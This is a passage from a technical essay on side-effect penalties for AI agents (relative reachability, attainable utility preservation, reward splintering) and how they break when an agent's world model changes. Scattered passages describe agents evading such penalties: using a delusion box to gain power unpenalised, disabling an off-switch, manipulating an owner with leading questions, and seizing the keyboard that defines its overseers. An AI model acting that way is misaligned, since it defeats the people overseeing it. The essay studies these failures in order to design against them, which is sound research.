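### Who sets the weights?

Krakovna and colleagues point out that people care about reaching some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight $w_s$ for each state. Suitable weights solve the shard problem. Each of the four old states has a weight of 1/4. If the designers keep the two whole-vase states at 1/4 and give each of the eighteen broken-vase states 1/36, the penalty for breaking the vase is again 0.5.

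To do this, the designers have to know which new states contain a broken vase. In general, the weights of all the new states that correspond to an old state $s$ must add up to $w_s$, so the designers need the kind of translation map a named penalty would have needed, but covering everything in the model rather than only vases.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, but feedback about the old model's states has the same problem as any other label made for that model. Leaving all the weights equal is also a choice, because it makes the weight of a broken vase depend on how many arrangements of shards the new model happens to distinguish.

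Computing reachability between all pairs of states is feasible only in small worlds, so they also propose using a set of representative states. Whoever picks that set also sets the weights. Ten states drawn at random from the twenty would include, on average, one with a whole vase.

A version defined for large models counts getting close to a state as partly reaching it, with closeness equal to $e^{-\delta}$ for some distance $\delta$. This doesn't reduce the number of shard states in the average, and the designers also have to choose a distance. If they measure distance in pixels, an image of a whole vase may be closer to an image of a heap of shards in the same light than to an image of the same vase with the curtains drawn.

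### Impact as a change in what people can attain

Alexander Turner, who had proposed whitelisting under the name TurnTrout, came to think that measuring changes in the world was a mistake. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that people find an event impactful when it changes how well they can get what they want, which he calls their *attainable utility*. Losing your keys, failing an important test or going blind matters a great deal to you, even though few objects, if any, change identity. An enormous rearrangement of stars that nobody can reach matters to no one.

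On this view, impact doesn't depend on a particular ontology. Someone who learns that her house is made of atoms has a new ontology, but she would mind a fire there just as much. Turner also observes that existential crises muddle people's sense of what is a big deal, and he thinks this wouldn't happen if that sense were mainly about the state of the world. This argument relies on introspection, and a rival theory could explain the same observation. Someone who doubts that love is real will also doubt whether losing it matters, even if her sense of impact is about love itself.

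Turner accepts any ontology that lets you represent what you care about, as long as it isn't ridiculous, such as one in which everything is a single state. A change of world model can break this condition. The door-only model in the table fails it for anyone who cares about vases, and no measure of attainable utility computed in that model could reflect a vase breaking.

A commenter on the post suggests that people get through such changes by revising a concept to suit the purposes it served. For example, landowners once owned everything above their land to an indefinite height, which caused no trouble until air travel, when people revised the concept of ownership. Turner replied that part of this confused him, because a person's core values seem undefined during an ontological crisis, so it is unclear what she would use to judge a new concept. The commenter answered that the core values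 are feelings, such as being safe or loved, which people compute from patterns in their senses. An artificial agent has nothing comparable to judge new concepts by unless its designers supply it.

Turner describes this as a theory of why people find things impactful, and says it doesn't yet settle what designers should implement. The theory could be right about people even if an algorithm based on it depends heavily on the agent's world model.

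### Attainable utility preservation

The algorithm is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ besides its task reward $R$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

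$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The formula measures the agent's own abilities, whereas Turner's theory concerns what people can attain. The hope is that an action that damages the agent's ability to achieve many goals will probably also damage its ability to achieve the one the designers should have written. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch without a penalty.

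Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary rewards drawn at random for every state. The full version achieved the best outcome in all five. In one world they also varied the number of random rewards, and five were enough. Relative reachability failed in two worlds, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to counting only losses, and they expect it to pass all five with AUP's choices on both.

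Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable utility generalises relative reachability, roughly because the designers could include one reward function for each state. Random rewards turn out to be even more sensitive to how the model divides the shards. Suppose a patient agent goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. If it can reach $n$ states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, the best one is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. Breaking the vase reduces $n$ from 4 to 2 in the old model and from 20 to 18 in the new one, so the scaled penalties, averaged over many goals, are

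$$\frac{4/5 - 2/3}{4/5} = \frac{1}{6} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20/21 - 18/19}{20/21} = \frac{1}{190}$$

The relative reachability penalty fell to a fifth of its old value, but this penalty falls to about a thirtieth, because an agent with eighteen states left can nearly always find one of almost equal value.

### Ghosts and delusion boxes

In a comment on Turner's post, John Wentworth objects that a utility function depends on variables in someone's world model, which may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. An AI system could try to preserve how happy people can *expect* the ghosts to be, but it could succeed by leaving people able to fool themselves. A penalty based on the human simulator has a similar problem, since it covers only damage that people would notice. If the system instead tries to preserve how happy the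 ghosts can really be, it is unclear what in the world it should leave alone.

Turner agreed and added another case. A driver is about to go off a cliff and will realise it if she keeps thinking, which would lower her estimate of what she can attain. A system that protects her estimate would distract her. He concluded that the formal definitions weren't ready to be used as an explicit objective, and that AUP is meant to get around this by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. This is a reasonable aim for a very capable system, but like Armstrong and Levinstein's approach with billions of variables, it doesn't protect a single vase.

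In another exchange below the post, one commenter worried that a system would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the ontology people use. Another replied that slightly wrong auxiliary goals would probably do less harm than a slightly wrong main goal, and Turner agreed. This seems right, since a faulty auxiliary goal weakens a restraint without giving the agent a new aim. But a weakened restraint can still allow harm, as when the penalty is only 1/190 and the robot would break the vase.

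Armstrong, in a post written with Rebecca Gorman, makes the broader criticism that an agent's attainable utility is a good guide to its power and side effects in typical situations but not in general ones, where preserving it no longer limits either. He describes this as a splintering of the concepts "power" and "side effect", but says it could equally be called a broken correlation. The second description fits a penalty better, because the program keeps computing the same quantity after it has stopped tracking harm. New options for the agent are enough to cause this, even if its world model stays the same.

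Turner replied to objections of this kind by arguing that an agent can hardly become very powerful without getting better at most goals, which the penalty would detect. He has since accepted that an agent could get around a penalty based on random goals. It could use a delusion box, the device that alters the agent's observations, to keep its attainable utilities constant while it gained power.

### Where the auxiliary goals are defined

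Goals defined on observations need no translation when the agent's world model changes, but they are the most vulnerable to a delusion box because, as de Blanc pointed out, an agent can manipulate its sensor readings. A robot with a photograph of a whole vase could break the real vase and still achieve the goal of seeing a whole one, so the penalty would be close to zero.

Designers could define the goals on hand-written features instead. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and reusing the three $Q$-functions when it gets a more ambitious task. The penalty would then discourage the agent from interfering with vases, though nobody had listed the ways it could do so. However, the designers have still named vases, and a $Q$-function that takes states of the old model as input can't be used with the new model, just as $f_1$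 couldn't. The designers can repeat the training with the new model if a person or a separate device scored it originally, but if the score came from a variable in the old model, they first have to translate that variable.

The remaining option is to let a neural network invent the goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, did this in SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life with billions of possible states. Training had three stages:

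- For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed each view of the game to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
- For the next million steps, a second network learned $Q$ for that reward.
- For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task under the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

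The game's task rewards ignored the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
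| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These were good results for 2020, especially with a goal that nobody had chosen. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and the results varied with the set of environments and the encoding. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the screen, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but by little or nothing in the others. A cruder penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks, but its agents earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random.

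### Replacing the encoder

Turner and colleagues fixed both networks before the penalty took effect, so their results don't show what replacing either one would do. The formula suggests that replacing only the encoder would have no effect at first, because the penalty uses the $Q$-network, which has already learned its goal. Problems would start when developers trained a new $Q$-network on the new encoder's output.

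Suppose the old encoder gives 1 for a whole vase and 0 for shards. The auxiliary goal is then to have a whole vase, and breaking it loses all the future reward. Suppose the new encoder gives 0 for a whole vase and 1 for shards. It compresses the picture equally well, because the other half of the autoencoder can simply learn to read the number the other way round. But the auxiliary goal is now to have shards, and the robot can get shards whenever it likes. Breaking the vase now instead of one step later gains it only one step's reward. With SafeLife's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$, and no scaling, the two penalties are

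$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \approx 32.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma = 0.97$$

So an arbitrary choice of sign almost removes the penalty, even though it makes no difference to how well the encoder works. Developers could guard against this by using both the number and its reverse as auxiliary goals, since the average penalty would then be about 16.7 with either encoder.

Using two goals wouldn't help if the new encoder's number summarised something else, such as the light in the room. Turner and colleagues caution that the auxiliary rewards aren't comparable between training runs. A change of units is another risk, because the SafeLife version doesn't divide the penalty by the agent's total ability. If the new encoder's numbers were ten times larger, the penalty would be too, which would have the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. Turner and colleagues found that agents stopped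 moving altogether when $\lambda$ was too high.

Later work has taken up other parts of the problem. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also uses SafeLife, and stresses how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that applies to many settings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the $Q$-functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. They also adjust $\lambda$ after every action:

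$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In tests on software repair and text-based games, in which the overseers stayed the same, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

This kind of adjustment could partly repair a penalty that an update has weakened. In the twenty-state room, the robot goes around the vase only if the scale of the penalty is above 40, and the designers had set it to 12. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 10$, each broken vase adds 9.5 to the scale, so three in a row raise it to 40.5. Each delivery without a breakage then lowers it by 0.5, and after two such deliveries the robot breaks another vase. In the long run, it breaks a vase in about one of every twenty deliveries,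 which is the rate the designers said they would accept.

The adjustment can't help with a harmful action that every overseer scores the same as doing nothing, because the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. It also requires something outside the new model to detect each breakage and report it as $\ell_t$, so the designers again need a working detector for broken vases.

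## What should happen when the old term has several possible successors?

Designers who go back to naming what they want to protect may find that more than one variable in the new model fits the old name. On the training ponds, "high oxygen" and "low nutrients" both match the old label "pond clean", but the agent's fast plan keeps the oxygen high and lets the nutrients rise. In some cases, more measurements might show which successor is right. In others, the choice would still be open even if the agent knew every relevant fact about the pond, because it depends on what people want.

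### Choices that no measurement can settle

Carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon and have two more neutrons, but neither fact determines whether they count as carbon in a diamond. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if biologists agreed about the size of a chimpanzee's frontal cortex, its capacity for empathy and its lack of recursive language, people would still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would answer that question by choosing the thresholds, perhaps without noticing.

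*Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. A psychologist might find it convenient to say that these people experience something other than "true happiness". If an agent whose goal is to increase happiness adopts that definition, it can sacrifice their happiness for other ends. Narrowing the definition of a protected variable has the same effect, because whatever the new definition excludes loses its protection.

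People made this kind of choice when air travel led them to revise the ownership of land "upwards", the example from a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Suppose designers penalised a wheeled delivery robot for trespassing, then put the same software in a drone. "Trespass" could now mean crossing the boundary at any height, flying low enough to bother the owner, or landing. No measurement of the air would show which meaning to use. The drone gets the most reward if only landing counts, so there is good reason not to let it choose.

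The pond is a mixed case. It is a question of fact whether extra nutrients will feed algae and suffocate the fish, but whether a weedy pond full of healthy fish is still "clean" may depend on whether the owner fishes in it or swims in it.

### What should stay fixed

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of smaller parts, they should by default value that arrangement of parts as they valued the whole. In its example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth never existed and stop caring, or they could go on valuing warm water and preferring a warm summer to a cold winter. The article recommends the second response, without claiming that people actually react this way.

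Under this default, a penalty can't become zero merely because the new model has no variable called "pond clean". The default also suggests asking the designers what they would have written if they had known about oxygen and nutrients from the start.

Consistency alone doesn't support the default, as the article concedes. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who values moving particles. An agent that has lost its penalty also has coherent preferences, and it has no reason of its own to want the penalty back, so the designers have to arrange the rescue before the agent acts on the new model.

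The default is less helpful when the old term covered several things. The article's example is a culture that valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. After learning that these have little in common physically, its members might value both or decide that they had cared about only one. In the pond, the default carries the value of "clean" over to water with high oxygen and low nutrients, but it doesn't determine the value of water with only one of these properties.

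Economists have asked a related question about people who become aware of new possibilities. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out, so it cannot add an outcome that a person had never considered. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) describe a state of the world by listing the consequence of each available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number of states to $3^2 = 9$. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two, giving $2^3 = 8$.

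They require two things to survive the discovery:

- **Attitudes to risk.** The person ranks gambles over the old consequences in the same order as before.
- **Relative probabilities.** If one old state was four times as likely as another, it still is. If the old states have split, this applies to the total probability of each one's parts.

Suppose an agent thinks the fast plan will leave the pond clean with probability 0.8 and dirty with probability 0.2. It then becomes aware of a third outcome, high oxygen with high nutrients, and assigns it probability 0.5. The other two probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

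The condition on risk rules out letting the penalty lapse. Before the update, the agent preferred a reward of 7 with a clean pond to a reward of 10 with a dirty one, because the dirty pond carried a penalty of 20. Without the penalty, this preference would reverse. "High oxygen" and "low nutrients" both satisfy the condition, since they differ only about ponds that the old model couldn't describe. The condition therefore catches the mistakes that a test on the old labels would catch, but like that test, it can't decide between the two successors. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a newly discovered event. It also doesn't determine how good or bad a new consequence is, and requires only that the new scale of values agree with the old one on the old consequences.

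Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the condition on probabilities isn't a general requirement of rationality. In their first example, a filmgoer thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. If she realises that the film could be a drama, or that its language could be easy or difficult, it seems natural to keep the ratio at two to one. But a new concept can also change how the old ones relate to each other, and then no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. For instance, an agent might think a pond four times as likely to stay clean this summer as to become dirty. If an update then gives it the concept of fertiliser run-off, and there is a field uphill, it would be foolish to keep the ratio at four to one.

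A defender could reply that this agent has learned something about the field as well as acquiring a concept. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers other counterexamples, from Anna Mahtani, by separating these two stages. For a penalty, it seems right for the designers to settle first which new variables the old term refers to, and only then let the agent revise its beliefs about them.

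There is a little experimental evidence about people. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that he and Ma tested whether attitudes to risk stay the same when awareness grows, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that they do. Their participants only became aware of extra lottery outcomes, a much smaller change than a new understanding of what a person is.

### The most probable meaning can be a bad choice

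The simplest rule for an uncertain agent is to adopt the most probable successor, but the result can depend on how many versions each candidate is divided into. Schipper gives an example about beliefs rather than penalties. Someone is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and then becomes aware of a new distinction. The first set can be extended to cover the distinction in ten ways, so each version gets 9%, while the second has only one extension and keeps its 10%. If she picks the most probable option, she switches to the set she had considered unlikely, although her overall confidence in the two sets hasn't changed.

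The same thing can happen to a protected variable. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that "clean" means fit for fish and 10% sure that it means free of litter. In a new model, "fit for fish" could mean any of ten chemical standards, all of which limit nutrients. Each standard has a 9% probability, so the most probable single meaning of "clean" is now "free of litter", under which the fast plan has no penalty. An agent that averaged over all eleven meanings would expect a penalty of 18 for the fast plan and follow the careful one.

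### Averages and worst cases

Averaging can still lead the agent to cause damage. Let $p$ be the probability that rising nutrients count as damage. The fast plan is then worth $10 - 20p$ on average, so the agent again prefers it to the careful plan whenever $p$ is below 0.15. If the agent looks after a thousand ponds with $p = 0.1$, and whether rising nutrients count as damage varies independently from owner to owner, it damages about a hundred of them.

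A worst-case rule gives each plan the lowest score it gets under any candidate meaning. The fast plan scores −10 under this rule for every $p$ above zero, so the agent always follows the careful plan. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a *smooth minimum* as an initial form of caution. One common version is

$$S = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big[(1-p)\,e^{-k u_1} + p\,e^{-k u_2}\Big]$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are a plan's scores if rising nutrients are harmless and if they are damage. When $k$ is close to zero, $S$ is close to the average. When $k$ is very large, it is close to the worst case. At $k = 0.1$, the agent switches to the careful plan once $p$ exceeds about 0.055. The table shows the scores for $p = 0.1$.

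| Rule | Fast plan | Careful plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable meaning | 10 | 7 | Fast |
| Average | 8 | 7 | Fast |
| Smooth minimum, $k = 0.1$ | 5.1 | 7 | Careful |
| Worst case | −10 | 7 | Careful |

The worst-case rule can stop an agent from doing anything as the number of candidates grows, even if it looks safe with two. Suppose somebody adds a candidate, with a probability of 0.01, under which a clean pond must also keep its water level. The careful plan changes the water level, so its worst score drops to 7 − 20 = −13. The fast plan's worst score is still −10, so the agent does nothing. A smooth minimum with $k = 0.1$ gives the careful plan 6.4, so the agent continues to work, but with $k = 0.5$ it gives −3.8 and the agent stops.

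If the list of candidate meanings is long, almost every plan will count as harmful under at least one of them. If a plan has an independent one-in-ten chance of counting as damage under each meaning, it has a 12% chance of being harmless under all of twenty candidates and about a 0.5% chance under all of fifty. Designers could ignore very improbable meanings, but they would have to choose a cutoff, and Schipper's example shows that a new model can make a meaning improbable merely by dividing it into versions.

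### What an answer is worth

The agent could instead ask the owner. With a truthful answer it follows the careful plan if rising nutrients count as damage and the fast plan if they don't, so before asking it can expect

$$7p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 3p$$

At $p = 0.1$, the expected value is 9.7 with an answer and 8 for an averaging agent without one, so the answer is worth 1.7. At $p = 0.5$, the values are 8.5 and 7, so the answer is worth 1.5. The answer is worth most, 2.55, at $p = 0.15$, where the two plans have equal averages.

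*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a way for an agent to detect that its reward has splintered, and on this example it gives the same numbers. The agent weights each candidate reward $R_i$ by how simple it is and how well it fits the labelled data. It then compares what it could achieve by maximising each candidate separately with what it could achieve by maximising the mixture. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the difference can be written as

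$$\sum_i w_i \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_i] \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_i]$$

For the pond, with weights $1-p$ and $p$, this is $(10 - 3p) - \max(10 - 20p,\, 7)$, which equals the value of a truthful answer. When the difference passes a threshold, the agent treats its reward as splintered. A sensible threshold would therefore be the loss from interrupting the owner, provided the weights are reasonable probabilities.

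An agent that acts cautiously won't necessarily consult people. A strict worst-case agent, for example, would never ask if asking reduced its reward at all. In its worst case, the owner answers that the nutrients count as damage, and the agent gets less than the 7 it could have earned without asking.

### Methods that act cautiously or ask

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *inverse reward design* in 2017. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, rather than as a complete statement of it. If $\tilde w$ is the written set of weights and $w$ the true one, the method assumes

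$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(c\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^\top f \mid \tilde w\,]\big)$$

The expectation is how well an agent following $\tilde w$ would score under the true weights in the environments the designers had in mind, and $c$ represents how carefully they chose $\tilde w$. A candidate for the true reward stays plausible if an agent following the written reward would have scored well on it in those environments. In the original experiments, designers wrote a reward for a grid world containing grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encountered lava. The written reward gave no useful information about lava, so lava's true value could have been almost anything. The robot planned for a bad plausible value and went around the lava.

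This works well for the pond penalty. Oxygen and nutrients changed together on the training ponds, so any two weights that add up to 20 would have worked equally well. If every such split is equally likely, the weight on nutrients averages 10, the fast plan is worth 0, and even an agent that averages over the splits chooses the careful plan. The water level varied independently and the designers' label did not depend on it, so the agent has evidence that the water level's weight is close to zero, which keeps the careful plan available.

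The same reasoning makes the agent avoid anything that never occurred in training. If the new terrain had been harmless sand, the robot would have gone around that too. A new world model may contain many variables that were constant during training, and a risk-averse agent could avoid changing any of them. At least one later project tried to scale up inverse reward design and found it hard to get working.

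Zhang, Durfee and Singh's 2018 approach deals with this by having the agent choose which questions to ask a person. The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked, and may ask about a limited number of them. It picks the questions that minimise its *maximum regret*, the most it could lose compared with an agent that knew from the start which features it may change. For example, if the pond agent is unsure about both nutrients and water level and can ask about only one, it asks about the one that gives the lower maximum regret.

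| Question | Largest regret if the answer is "you may change it" | Largest regret if the answer is "you may not" |
|---|---|---|
| May nutrients change? | 0 (it earns 10) | 7 (the careful plan may have been fine) |
| May the water level change? | 3 (it earns 7, and 10 may have been fine) | 10 (the fast plan may have been fine) |

It asks about nutrients because doing so lowers its maximum possible regret from 10 to 7. Unlike the worst-case agent, it has a reason to ask. It also ignores features that no potentially best plan would change, so it may need only a few questions even when the vocabulary is large. In simulations, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's procedure was much faster than an exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best heuristic they knew of. Their features already had a definite meaning to the person answering.

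Stuart Armstrong's *concept extrapolation* is aimed more directly at changes of world model. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a program that detects when features that used to occur together no longer do. It then generates several versions of the reward, and can mix them cautiously or ask a person to choose. He regards asking as a stopgap for current systems, and thinks the harder task is to include the right version among the candidates.

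Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark for this problem. The training images show smiling faces with the word "happy" and unsmiling faces with the word "sad", so a classifier could use either the face or the word. The program has to produce a classifier for each. A simpler task uses images of two stacked handwritten digits, both zeros or both ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could instead use one curve of one digit. Armstrong found that unlabelled examples reduce this ambiguity. If the program is given many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can vary independently but the two halves of a single digit can't.

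The pond developers could use this idea without labelling more ponds. They may have very few ponds labelled "clean" or "dirty", but unlabelled measurements from many others would show that oxygen and nutrient levels don't always go together. Both interpretations would then be on the list before the agent considered the fast plan. The measurements still wouldn't determine which interpretation the penalty should use.

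According to Armstrong, fairly standard training methods were enough to separate the features in images. This is encouraging, but a classifier doesn't search through plans, and the benchmark tests whether a program can find the alternatives, not whether an agent acts safely on them. Armstrong also mentions CoinRun, a simple platform game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, which was always on the right in training. He expected the method to help, though it hadn't yet been extended to agents. He says that how well concepts extrapolate is mainly an empirical question, because it is easy to construct toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it can't.

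Filan raised a difficulty for cautious mixtures. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that he always will, and another is that he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two are exact opposites, and no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong accepted that cautious mixtures don't work for strictly opposed values, but replied that nothing in people's behaviour supports such a reversal and that strange extrapolations tend to cancel out. If one version of a penalty of 20 drops to 0 and another rises to 40, they do average to 20, but under a worst-case rule they don't cancel, because the agent uses 40. Filan objected that somebody still has to specify which reversals count as strange. Armstrong's answer relied on simplicity and on evidence about what people want their own preferences to be like.

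### When asking stops working

Every method in which the agent asks a person assumes that it can find the right person, and an update to the world model can break the description of that person along with the penalty. Arbital considers defining the programmers through a particular sensor, such as whoever types at a certain keyboard. This definition survives most changes of model, but anyone or anything that controls the keyboard, including the agent, can supply the answers. A broader description would let the agent recognise its programmers through a new camera, but it has to be translated like any other term. For a household robot, the keyboard is probably the better choice, as long as the developers treat it as off limits to the robot.

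The person may also not understand the question. An owner can judge whether a pond looks clean, but may not know whether a given concentration of phosphate is harmful. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the owner's answer is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the phosphate is harmful. After hearing "harmless", the agent gives damage a probability of 0.1, which is low enough for it to choose the fast plan. The answer is then worth 0.5 instead of 1.5. If the owner is wrong one time in five, the probability of damage after "harmless" is 0.2, the agent follows the careful plan whatever the owner tells it, and the answer is worth nothing. Developers could reduce this problem by asking about consequences the owner does understand, such as whether it would be acceptable for the water to turn green in August, but the agent's model then has to predict those consequences correctly.

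An agent can also have a reason to seek a particular answer. Suppose the penalty is defined as whatever the owner says it is. The agent earns 10 if the owner approves the fast plan and 7 otherwise. If the agent words the question plainly, the owner answers truthfully and approves half the time. A leading question also gets approval in eight out of ten cases where the nutrients would do damage, which raises the overall approval rate to 90%. The agent can expect 8.5 from the plain question and 9.7 from the leading one, so it asks the leading one.

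*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an agent in this position as close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. It suggests training the agent on questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and letting it ask about further examples. But a sufficiently capable agent could find two questions that both pass as honest and lead to opposite answers. According to the post, people then have nothing left to teach the agent, and it would have to extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution. A side-effect penalty has a better fallback, because the designers can require the agent to treat the change as damage in that case. In the pond example, the resulting loss is at most 3.

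A commenter on the post suggests that the algorithm that chooses the questions shouldn't have the same goals as the one that chooses the actions. For example, the designers could reward the first only for predicting what the owner will think a year later.

### Treating a meaning as a historical fact

Under Arbital's proposal, an agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as historical fact. This would give deeper protection, if somebody could make it work. The agent would have to discover what "clean" meant when the owner set the penalty, and would treat any answer it gets only as evidence of that meaning.

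The two questions about the pond show how this changes the agent's incentives. Suppose it still starts with $p = 0.5$ and knows how the owner responds to each wording. If it asks the leading question and gets approval, the probability that the nutrients are damage only falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

This is far above 0.15, so the agent follows the careful plan anyway and earns 7. The plain question is worth 8.5, so the agent now prefers honest questions, because a misleading answer gives it less information about something it can't change. It would also gain nothing by removing a vase's handles so that it no longer matched the description, since the object was a vase when the penalty took effect.

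An agent that treats the meaning as a fact can keep learning about it, unlike an agent with a frozen match. But it needs a reasonably accurate idea of how its questions influence people. If it wrongly believes that the leading question gets truthful answers, it may be misled, although it has no motive to mislead itself.

For some terms, there may be no fact about which successor the person meant. An owner who had never heard of nutrients had no opinion about them, and nobody who wrote "upwards" in a deed was thinking of aircraft. Designers could ask the agent to estimate what the person would have decided at the time, after a fair explanation. The agent can't influence that hypothetical decision either, but nobody can observe it directly, and designers would have to define "fair".

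Tying a term to its original meaning can also preserve its author's mistakes. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of successful extrapolation on AXRP is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which goes well beyond what the authors intended. Keeping the original meaning therefore makes most sense as a requirement on the agent. People could still deliberately amend the penalty, as they revised the ownership of land, but the agent would have to score its plans so that it gained nothing by causing an amendment.

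### Inspecting an update before the agent acts on it

Developers could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by withholding each new model until they have checked it. Until then, the agent would keep planning with the old model and penalty. Arbital describes this kind of inspection as most promising for a system that carries out instructions without redesigning itself and whose algorithms its programmers understand, because they may then know that its representation won't change suddenly.

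The amount of work depends on how many variables need checking and how often. If each check takes half an hour, checking six protected variables takes three hours, which is manageable for a weekly update. Checking ten thousand would take 5,000 hours. Developers have no natural point at which to inspect an agent that learns continuously, but they could let a copy learn in the background and release a checked version once a week.

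The developers can also reduce the work by examining only the plans whose scores depend on which candidate meaning is used. Before releasing the pond update, they could use the new model to score the agent's likely plans under each candidate meaning of "clean". The careful plan scores the same under "high oxygen" as under "low nutrients", and so does doing nothing, but the fast plan's scores differ by 20. The developers then have one question for the owner, which they can ask without involving the agent. If "high oxygen" had been the only candidate, they would have found no difference and released a model under which the agent follows the fast plan.

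For a large neural network, the check is only as reliable as the probe or reporter that the developers use to read the network. Delaying the update during the check can also do harm. A pond will usually be fine if its caretaker works with last week's model for a few more days. But if the update corrects a dangerous error, such as a driving system's failure to recognise cyclists at night, the old model may do more damage during the inspection than the new one would. The developers would then do better to take the vehicle off the road until they have finished.
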